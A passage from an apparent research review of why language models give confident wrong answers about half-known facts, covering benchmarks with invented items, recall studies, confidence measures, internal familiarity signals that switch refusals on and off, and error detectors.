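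Some of this spread comes from differences between the tests. The questions about invented things ask for a description, while those about real facts ask for a name or a number. The Wikipedia pages range from obscure to prominent, and nobody sorted the facts by how well each model knew them. Still, acceptance rates also differed greatly between the two sets of invented things, where the questions were much more alike. Haiku was almost seven times as likely to accept an invented species or medicine as an invented business, event or product, while Mistral 7B was only 1.2 times as likely. A low rate also doesn't always mean that a model recognised an invention. The Gemma models declined every question about invented medicines because they decline to discuss any medicine, real or not.

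### The effect of the question and the instructions

Even when the invented items are all of one type, a model's error rate depends on what the question asks for. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SyntHal to find out why models make up answers for some relations and decline to answer for others. It has 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or the country a landmark is in.

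Their explanation starts from how a model represents things internally, as long lists of numbers, or vectors. For some relations, one fixed formula turns the vector for any subject into roughly the vector for its answer. If *s* is the vector for a star and *o* the vector for its constellation, the formula is

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

where *W* and *b* are the same for every star. Lu and colleagues fitted *W* and *b* to three-quarters of a set of real pairs and tested them on the rest. They measured how much closer in direction the formula's output came to the true answer than the subject's own vector was:

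$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of}\;\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

A high score means the relation is close to linear. In the paper's examples, the relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62, between a star and its constellation 0.92, and between a landmark and its country 0.94.

The four main models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, made up more answers about invented subjects when the relation had a higher linearity score, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that when a relation is linear, the model can apply a formula to an unfamiliar name and produce a plausible answer. One model, for example, placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. When no formula fits, they suggest, the model has no easy way to produce an answer and is more likely to decline.

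The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. A simpler explanation is that linear relations often have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy however the model represents them. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the number of different answers in common use, the effect of linearity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), though it remained significant after most of their other adjustments.

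The models answered questions about real people, companies and places correctly more often when the relation was more linear. So their answers about real subjects tend to be most reliable on the same relations where they invent the most about made-up subjects. A test using invented landmarks would make questions about a landmark's country look especially risky, even though a user asking about real landmarks would probably get better answers than usual. The wrong answers for these relations were also more plausible, and so presumably harder for a user to notice.

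Instructions had an even larger effect. Lu and colleagues asked the four models the same 3,000 questions under three system prompts. The table shows the share of questions on which each model made up an answer.

| Instruction | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a single short phrase | 63.5% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 87.1% |
| No instruction | 37.8% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
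| Answer only if you know; otherwise say "I don't know" | 0% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 7B had the highest rate under the first instruction and tied for the lowest under the third, although the questions were the same. A ranking of models under one prompt may therefore not predict their ranking on the same invented items under another prompt, let alone on real ones. The near-zero rates in the last row don't show that the models would be equally careful about half-known facts. An instruction to answer only if it knows gives a model good reason to decline a question about Tedoso Hall, but the model may well treat a half-known fact, such as the date of the treaty of 1871, as known.

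### Rare can mean unknown or half-known

Fan and colleagues also studied a different kind of rarity from Jung and Gonen. A concept that appears at most 15 times in 2.6 trillion tokens is probably almost unknown to the models Jung and Gonen tested, most of which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. A paper with 40 citations has its title in at least 40 reference lists, many of them copied across several websites, and the models Fan and colleagues tested included GPT-5.2. Those models may have half-known many of the niche papers, at least to the extent of recognising their subjects.

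If so, the two studies fit together. Models would treat a real thing they have never learned about much as they treat an invented one, because they have no information about either. They would behave differently when they have learned something about the real thing, as the traces explanation predicts. On that reading, Jung and Gonen's correlation supports using invented items as a substitute for unknown facts, while the critics are mainly concerned with half-known ones.

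This is the most likely interpretation, but neither study tested it. Fan and colleagues point out that what counts as niche depends on the model, and they didn't measure what each model knew. Dolma's counts are exact only for OLMo-7B, since the other models learned from different data. They also count mentions of a concept's name rather than of the fact in question. A festival mentioned 15 times could have its founding date given every time, while one mentioned 500 times could have it given only once.

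In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues set invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, fairly often or very often. If partial knowledge makes models more likely to guess, they might invent the most about places in the middle group, where they have some information but too little to rule out the business. The paper reports that models accepted the fewest invented items in the middle group, but then explains why they hallucinated more there. Until the researchers resolve this contradiction, the result can't count as evidence for either side.

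### What would settle the question

A partial answer would take little work. Many of Jung and Gonen's rare concepts come from Wikidata, which often records the date and place of an event, so someone could grade the answers the eight models have already given against those records. This would allow a comparison of error rates instead of abstention rates, though it still wouldn't separate unknown concepts from half-known ones.

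To test this, researchers would have to sort real items into unknown and half-known for each model by repeated sampling. They would then ask the model the same questions, under the same instructions, about both groups and about invented items with equally convincing names. If the traces explanation is right, error rates should be similar for invented and unknown items and clearly higher for half-known ones. If all three rates were similar, or if the half-known rate were a steady multiple of the invented one across many models and prompts, tests that use only invented items would be enough.

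Even if the error rate on half-known facts is a steady multiple of the error rate on invented items across today's models, training might change that multiple. Suppose developers train model C to decline invented items, and its error rate on them falls from 20% to 5%. If C has learned to judge its own memory better, its 80% error rate on half-known facts should fall too. If it has only learned what invented names look like, that rate will stay at 80%, and C will tie with A on a test of invented items while being wrong four times as often about half-known facts. Measuring both rates before and after training would show which had happened.

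## How often models are confidently wrong about half-known facts

Model C's 80% error rate on half-known facts was invented. To get a real figure, researchers would need to measure three things for each fact: whether the model partly knows it, whether the model's answer is wrong, and how confident the model is in that answer. Most studies measure only one or two of these, and they measure confidence in different ways, so we can't simply average their results.

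### Stored facts that models fail to recall

WikiProfile, the benchmark behind Calderon and colleagues' results, provides the first two measurements for unstable recall. Each of its 2,150 facts has ten questions: the two storage tasks, the four recall questions and a multiple-choice version of each recall question. The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times with reasoning and eight without, and collected about 4.5 million responses.

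Without reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11–12%. Most of these failures were on facts the models had stored. For GPT-5.2, this was true of more than 70% of the facts it could not recall even with reasoning.

Recall failed most often on obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But when it answered without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Recall was also worse when a question reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts on reversed questions and 82.9% on questions that followed the original order. Reversed questions were no harder in the multiple-choice version, so the models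 could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but at most 20% of those they hadn't, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has already learned.

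However, a failure to recall a fact isn't necessarily a confident error. A fact counts as unrecalled even if the model gets three of the four questions right every time. The scoring also ignores refusals and partly right answers, but these made up less than 5% of responses, so most failures must have involved definite wrong answers. Still, the instructions asked for only the answer, so the models had no room to hedge and little encouragement to decline. The results show that even the best models half-know many facts, but not how often these models would give a user a wrong answer without hedging, or what probability they assigned to that answer.

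### Confident errors on facts a model seems to know

Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every question from two sets of trivia, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. About two-thirds of the TriviaQA facts and a third of the Natural Questions facts were known.

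They then asked about the known facts again with different instructions, some worded like ordinary requests for help, some giving the user a personality, and some demanding accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to give answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across all the instructions, recall was unstable, and the models got 4–6% of the known TriviaQA facts and 7–14% of the known Natural Questions facts wrong.

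To check that these errors differ from those caused by ignorance, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to resemble the pattern typical of right answers. This adds no information, so it should help only when a model already has the fact. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on facts the models had and 5–7% of those on facts they lacked. The difference supports the classification, although most of the errors in both groups remained.

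The researchers measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first word or piece of a word in the answer
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- how far repeated answers agree in meaning, known as semantic entropy

For each measure, the cut-off for "certain" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the fact were above the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These percentages exclude errors on missing facts.

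High-certainty errors make up a much smaller share of the known facts than of the errors. Mistral 7B got about 9% of its known Natural Questions facts wrong under ordinary instructions, and 40% of those errors were certain by the probability measure and 20% by semantic entropy. So the model made a high-certainty error on roughly 2–4% of the facts it had answered correctly six times in a row. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

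These errors are uncommon, but they don't appear to be random. The researchers tested Mistral on Natural Questions with two sets of ordinary instructions. Of the high-certainty errors that appeared under either set, about 41% appeared under both, compared with about 14% for equally large random samples of its errors. Rewording the question is therefore less likely to expose a high-certainty error than an ordinary one.

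The meaning of "certain" also varies between models. Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors on known facts. The version trained to follow instructions gave at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its errors. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 would therefore make the instruction-trained version look far more prone to confident errors, even if both models made the same mistakes.

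The study's main limitation here is that it dropped the most obvious half-known facts, the 3–5% of questions that a model answered correctly on some of its six tries but not all. That group is small partly because the test was short. In Gekhman and colleagues' much longer test, 40% of facts fell between always right and never right. It is unknown how certain the models would have been when they got the dropped questions wrong.

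### Wrong answers that are more popular than the right one

Models also make errors by giving an answer that is merely familiar or loosely connected with the subject. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs, and where basketball players were born. They defined confidence as the average probability of the words, or pieces of words, in the answer. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on it.

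When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in about 40–70% of cases, depending on the topic. For the five open models, it was 44–79%. The paper gives no baseline, so these figures are not strong evidence that models replace obscure names with famous ones. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from names about as popular as the right ones, roughly half would be more popular. Many of the results for films and songs are close to half.

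The medians for GPT-3.5 show how much the pattern depends on the topic.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Average confidence, all answers | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Popularity of the right answer, when the model was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer it gave | 5 | 39 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was less popular than the right one. It was much more popular only for players' birthplaces, where a big city is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the player. The researchers didn't test whether the models partly knew each fact, so these errors may reflect ignorance as much as half-knowledge.

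Their results on association are more informative. For each wrong answer, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention it together with the subject of the question. A film's producer, for example, often appears in articles with the film, so a model might name the producer when asked for the director. In the open models, the wrong answer shared more articles with the subject than the right answer did in 5–10% of errors about films, 9–16% about songs and 33–47% about birthplaces. For GPT-3.5, the range was about 20–40%. Errors of association are therefore common enough to matter, but they are a minority for films and songs.

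GPT-3.5 tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when more articles mentioned both that answer and the subject. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after adjustment for popularity. The open models had weaker correlations, from 0.14 to 0.46. For birthplaces, there was almost no correlation, perhaps because few articles mention a player and their home town together. The correlation was about as strong in Qwen2.5 32B as in the version with 7 billion parameters.

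Right answers usually have even stronger links to the subject than wrong ones, so the article count can help tell them apart. When Ni and colleagues combined the model's confidence with the article count, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.84 to 0.88. But all six models are old, Wikipedia is only a proxy for their training data, and the results are correlations, so something else about well-covered subjects might cause the higher confidence.

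### Fame and the choice between two names

A more recent experiment found that fame did not lead models to the wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of two similar scientists and a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Their simplest example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The correct answer is Fermi, but a model might still choose Einstein because his name is strongly linked to relativity.

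The test has 2,925 questions. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, and GPT-5.2 got 10–12% wrong. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, so the difficulty lay in recalling and using the facts rather than in comparing them.

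Each question also came with two simpler ones that asked about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. When a model got the main question wrong, it answered both simpler ones correctly in 36–80% of cases and got both wrong in at most 5.5%. The models could therefore state many of these facts when asked directly but failed to apply them. A test with only direct questions would miss this form of unstable recall.

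Models made errors less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a general preference for famous names caused the errors. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions but in only 45–57% of the errors. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from links between a particular person and a particular award, job or field, although they didn't measure those links.

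This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because Ni and colleagues let models produce any name, while Hu and colleagues offered two. A model choosing between two names can succeed just by knowing enough to rule out the wrong person, and it probably knows more about famous people. Both results fit the idea that a specific association contributes more to confident errors than fame does.

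The scientist questions provide little direct evidence about confidence, because the models had to choose a name and couldn't decline. The researchers also tested whether semantic entropy could identify Llama 3.1 8B's errors, but its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. The model's repeated answers agreed about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so a user would learn almost nothing about whether an answer was correct by asking again.

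### Knowing the subject without the exact detail

Medical codes are a demanding test of half-known facts, because a model may understand a diagnosis perfectly and still not know its code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of assigned codes that don't exist in the current American edition. When the researchers marked the phrases to be coded, the rate was 14% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

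These rates leave out a larger group of errors, which we can work out from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Right code | Real code for the wrong concept | Code that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Real codes for the wrong concept were two to four times as common as invented ones, and they are harder to catch because they would pass a simple check against the official list. The exact split is uncertain. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to help label the answers, which they acknowledge favours their own product. Some of the codes counted as wrong may be for a slightly broader or narrower concept than the correct one.

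Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is and how often models invented a code for it. Models invented codes only very slightly more often for rare concepts, which counts against a simple rule that obscure subjects cause more fabrication. However, the study counted how often a concept appears in discharge summaries, and a model can learn a code only from text that includes the code. A common diagnosis may appear in thousands of documents that never give its code. The result also covers only invented codes. Real but wrong codes, which were more common, might depend on frequency differently. The study did not measure the models' confidence.

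Religious law shows a similar contrast between the gist and the exact wording. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts. The best model answered 67.65% correctly and hallucinated on 21.25%. Hallucination rates reached 73% on tasks that need exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a contract, which human experts would regard as only moderately difficult. Models did better on tasks that experts would find harder, such as applying a ruling to a new case by analogy.

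Elmahjub and colleagues say this happens because models can generalise from the overall meaning of the law without having learned the texts precisely. If so, these errors are near misses on texts the models have partly learned. But the researchers didn't measure what each model had learned, and they also blame a general shortage of Islamic legal texts in the training data. Some of the difference could also come from grading, since a grader may be more likely to overlook an error in a long piece of legal reasoning than a condition missing from a list.

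They measure confidence by how rarely a model declines to answer. They say a model shows "confident incorrectness" if it answers fewer than half the questions correctly, hallucinates on more than a quarter, and abstains on fewer than 1%. This label describes the model as a whole, so it can't show whether the model was more likely to guess about texts it half-knew than about texts it had never seen.

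The same loss of precision occurs with historical dates. Wallat and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4 could give the year but not the day for at least a fifth of the events they tested.

### Errors in public chatbots

Chatbots in everyday use make similar errors, but the causes are harder to identify. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked their answers to 22 of them by hand (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). The answers to many questions were accurate, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency "in a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

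A more common error involved rules that differ between the four nations of the UK. Several models presented one nation's rule as if it applied in all four. Such an answer is right for some users and wrong for others, and users can't tell from it whether the rule applies to them. Apparently, the models either had not learned where the rule applied or left that out to keep the answer simple.

We can't treat a changed answer as a sign of unstable recall, because companies update their chatbots and many chatbots search the web. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. They had found new information rather than recalled an old fact on the second attempt.

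Models also get amounts and deadlines wrong in public use. The consumer group Which? reported that Meta's chatbot gave the wrong amount and timings for flight-delay compensation. A passenger could lose money by relying on such an answer, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

### Whether confident errors peak in the middle

Critics of tests based on unanswerable questions sometimes make a stronger claim than that confident errors occur on half-known facts. They suggest that such errors are most frequent there, because a model has enough information to feel sure but too little to be right. Testing this requires separating how often the model is wrong from how often its errors are confident:

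$$P(\text{confident error}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})$$

As a model becomes more familiar with a fact, the first term falls. If the second rises, the product may peak at intermediate familiarity, but not necessarily. The table shows two invented cases with the same error rates.

| Knowledge band | Wrong | Case A: errors that are confident | Case A: confident errors overall | Case B: errors that are confident | Case B: confident errors overall |
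|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 95% | 20% | 19% | 60% | 57% |
| Half-known | 50% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 35% |
| Known | 5% | 80% | 4% | 80% | 4% |

Confidence rises with familiarity in both cases, but confident errors peak at half-known facts only in case A. Half-known facts produce more confident errors than unknown ones here only if the share of errors that are confident is more than 1.9 times as high (95/50).

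When confidence means the probability a model assigns to its answer, the evidence looks more like case B. Ni and colleagues' models had an average confidence in their wrong answers of 0.78 for films, 0.78 for songs and 0.74 for birthplaces. The five open models answered 21–72% of the film questions correctly but only 4–13% of the birthplace questions. The models made many more errors about birthplaces, the topic they knew least about, and were nearly as confident in those errors as in their errors about films and songs. The comparison is loose because the three topics call for different kinds of answer.

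A peak in confident errors on half-known facts is more plausible when confidence means giving a definite answer instead of declining. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more on invented papers and artworks than on niche ones, which suggests that definite wrong answers become more common as a model moves from no knowledge to a little. WikiProfile shows that recall is better for the most-viewed pages than for the least-viewed. Together these results suggest that definite wrong answers rise and then fall as knowledge increases, but they come from different models, questions and instructions. WikiProfile also compares only the two ends of the popularity range, so it can't show what happens between them.

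The share of facts that a model has stored but fails to recall may also rise and then fall as models get larger. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of WikiProfile's facts, so this share could be at most 15%. The model with 27 billion parameters had failed to store only 23%, and the share peaked within the family at 40% without reasoning. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which had stored nearly all the facts, it was at most about a third. As a model learns more facts, the number it half-knows can therefore rise for a while, even as its total number of errors falls.

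## Whether a model's internal signals reveal that it only half-knows

Half-known facts would do much less harm if models could identify them, since models could then hedge or decline to answer on those alone. Researchers have searched models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers a model computes to produce each word of its answer, for a signal that would identify these facts. They have found a strong signal for whether a model recognises a name, but much weaker evidence of one for whether it has the particular detail the user wants.

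### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

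These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers artificially raised the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

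Researchers who traced the same process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, found that declining is the default:

1. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it.
2. A name that the model recognises activates a group of "known answer" features.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

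The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a sport, seemingly at random.

Half-known facts cause errors at the second step, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the requested detail. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper he had written.

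That is one traced example, and the account is incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have interesting effects. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded every name for which the model got just one attribute right. Their features therefore separate the names the model knows best from those it knows least, and the data lack the names most likely to involve half-known facts.

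In a separate search for features that differed between right and wrong answers, the best one in an older Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responded to statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation, so it may represent uncertainty in general. It could help find doubtful answers but would miss many.

### Familiarity without accuracy

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared the two kinds of signal in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Even in the smallest model, internal activity before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally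 well, so the signal didn't depend only on made-up spellings.

Accuracy was far behind. In order of size, the four models answered correctly all five times for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient grader, which didn't penalise answers for being cut short, raised those numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Among the famous athletes, no internal measure consistently separated right answers from wrong ones across all four models. Semantic entropy, which is based on agreement between repeated answers, did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The models almost never acted on their internal signal, declining twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about invented athletes.

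A follow-up study, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), tested whether a model's internal familiarity score reflects how well known a name is. It used 1,200 real Polish names, grouped into ten bands by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In models built for Polish or given extra training on it, the score rose with page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Their scores separated real names from invented ones but hardly reflected how well known the real ones were. If the same holds for other subjects, such models have little internal signal to distinguish slight knowledge of a person from thorough knowledge.

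Brzezinka also confirmed that familiarity can control refusal in a newer model. Gemma 4 12B refused 73% of questions about obscure and invented athletes. Pushing its activity towards "familiar" cut its refusals to zero, and it invented fluent biographies instead. Pushing the other way raised its refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Before any intervention, it refused 81% of the obscure athletes and 64% of the invented ones. With only 42 names in each group, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't match the pattern that Fan and colleagues found for niche papers and artworks. The most likely reason is that the model knew nothing about the obscure athletes.

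However, a familiarity signal leads to refusals only if training has connected the two. The largest models from the other three families had a similar signal, but none of them refused in 1,600 answers. Gemma 4 12B refused in 52–64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in 3% of those about real cities. That looks more like general caution about biographies than a judgement of what it knew.

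*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar split in a small model trained on Classical Chinese. Measured by the probabilities the model gave to the text, invented historical events were 2.39 times as surprising as real ones. Yet the model used more expressions of uncertainty when it knew the answer than when it didn't, because classical texts use such expressions as a matter of style.

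### Errors that look like recall

If internal activity mainly reflects familiarity, it should be a poor guide to errors about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues tested this by separating associated errors, which draw on what the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated errors, which don't. They counted an error as associated if blocking the model's attention to the subject's name shifted its predictions more than the same blocking did, on average, for correct answers.

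Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each completed 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Obama's birthplace is only an illustration, since the data did not include birthplaces. The table shows how Llama's responses varied with the number of people who look the subject up on Wikipedia.

| Response | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
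|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors about the least-viewed people and 29% of those about the most-viewed.

The model's internal activity was very similar for associated errors and right answers. Activity at the person's name was about equally strong for both, and slightly weaker for unassociated errors. Late in the computation, the unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while the associated errors were mixed in with the right answers.

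The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried a measure based on agreement between five sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal activity at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
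| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

No signal worked well on associated errors, and two were no better than chance. At a moderate threshold, one detector caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% while wrongly flagging 32% of right answers.

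Part of this gap comes from how the errors were labelled. Sorting errors by how strongly the name influenced them groups together those most like right answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, and point out that altering the activity at the name or at the end of the prompt showed the same similarity. But the labels may also affect the probability result, because blocking the name can cause a larger shift when a model concentrates its probability on one answer. Associated errors will therefore tend to have high probability. A different threshold would give different AUROCs. Even so, the group contains 1,406 wrong answers that standard detectors could barely tell from right ones, and relabelling them would not make them easier to detect.

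### What refusal training carries over

The same researchers trained Llama 3 8B to refuse. They used 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and 1,000 facts it had right, leaving those answers unchanged. The trained model refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of facts it had previously got right. On familiar subjects, then, the training made the model more reluctant to answer but no better at choosing when to refuse.

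When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues suggest that unassociated errors share an internal pattern, which the model can learn to link with refusal. Associated errors vary with the subject, so there is no single pattern to learn.

We can estimate the effect on users by applying the first set of refusal rates to 100 questions about the most-viewed people. This assumes that the rates don't depend on popularity, which the researchers didn't test.

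| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 52 | 37 |
| Associated error | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 47 |

The number of errors falls by two-thirds, though 15 right answers are lost too. But associated errors make up more than 60% of the errors that remain, up from 29%, and they are the ones other detectors are least likely to catch.

This matters for tests that reward a model for refusing unfamiliar questions. A model has learned nothing about an invented person, so its wrong answers about that person should nearly all be unassociated. If a developer trained a model this way and tested it on invented people, the refusal rate might approach 82%, but the test wouldn't show that the model still answered most of the questions on which it made associated errors. The experiment used one brief training method on small models. A better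 method might lead a model to refuse more of those questions, but a test with only invented items couldn't show whether it had.

### Evidence that models know more than they state

Other researchers have found signs of truth, not just familiarity, in models' internal activity. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. For example, if the right answer, 1871, ranks above 1872 but below 1870, the score for the treaty is 0.5. Rankings based on internal computations scored 40% higher on average than rankings based on the probabilities of the words. In some cases the internal ranking was perfect even though the model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

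This conflicts less with Cheang and colleagues' results than it seems to. Both answers in a pair concern the same subject, so familiarity with the subject can't determine which ranks higher. A detector's task is harder because it must compare a single answer with answers about other people, some famous and some obscure. A model's internal activity might be enough to rank Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace and still not reveal that "Chicago" is wrong when it is the only answer given.

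In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claimed that 50 labelled questions are enough to find a signal for correctness. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how closely they matched that difference. This method had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for word probabilities. The signal didn't carry over from science questions to questions about common misconceptions. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the researchers have abandoned their original conclusion.

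Much of the disagreement is about what internal signals add to what a model's output already shows. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that word probabilities barely distinguished true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on a test of common misconceptions. Five internal detectors were also close to chance, but two others averaged about 0.88 on another benchmark across 12 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) made a harder comparison by first combining the available output signals into one strong detector. Adding internal activity then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The second comparison is more useful to a developer who can already measure the outputs. Neither paper breaks these results down by associated and unassociated errors, so a high average could come mostly from the easier kind.

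A model may also be able to check its own answer by reasoning step by step. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) concludes that this can work if the model's parameters contain enough knowledge. Half-known facts may not always meet that condition. A model might correct itself if it has stored the treaty's date and merely recalls it unreliably, but could not if it only learned the decade.

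### Removing a misleading clue

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, looked for errors of association by changing the question. In one example, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. It chose Clapton even though the All-Stars clue rules him out, perhaps because it linked Warner Bros. more strongly with him.

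Their method finds the phrase that most affects the model's preference between the two names, deletes it and asks again. After a wrong answer, the model often switches to the right one, whereas after a right answer it more often becomes undecided. This difference gave an AUROC of 0.91 on scientist questions of the type Hu and colleagues devised, counting only those where the model had shown it knew the relevant facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had done barely better than chance on the scientist questions.

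Tong and colleagues also found some of the best evidence that repetition in training causes such errors. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, and trained models on data in which one of the shared facts appeared more often for one person than for the other. The models then favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact. On the researchers' scale, the effect grew from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3 as the imbalance increased, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

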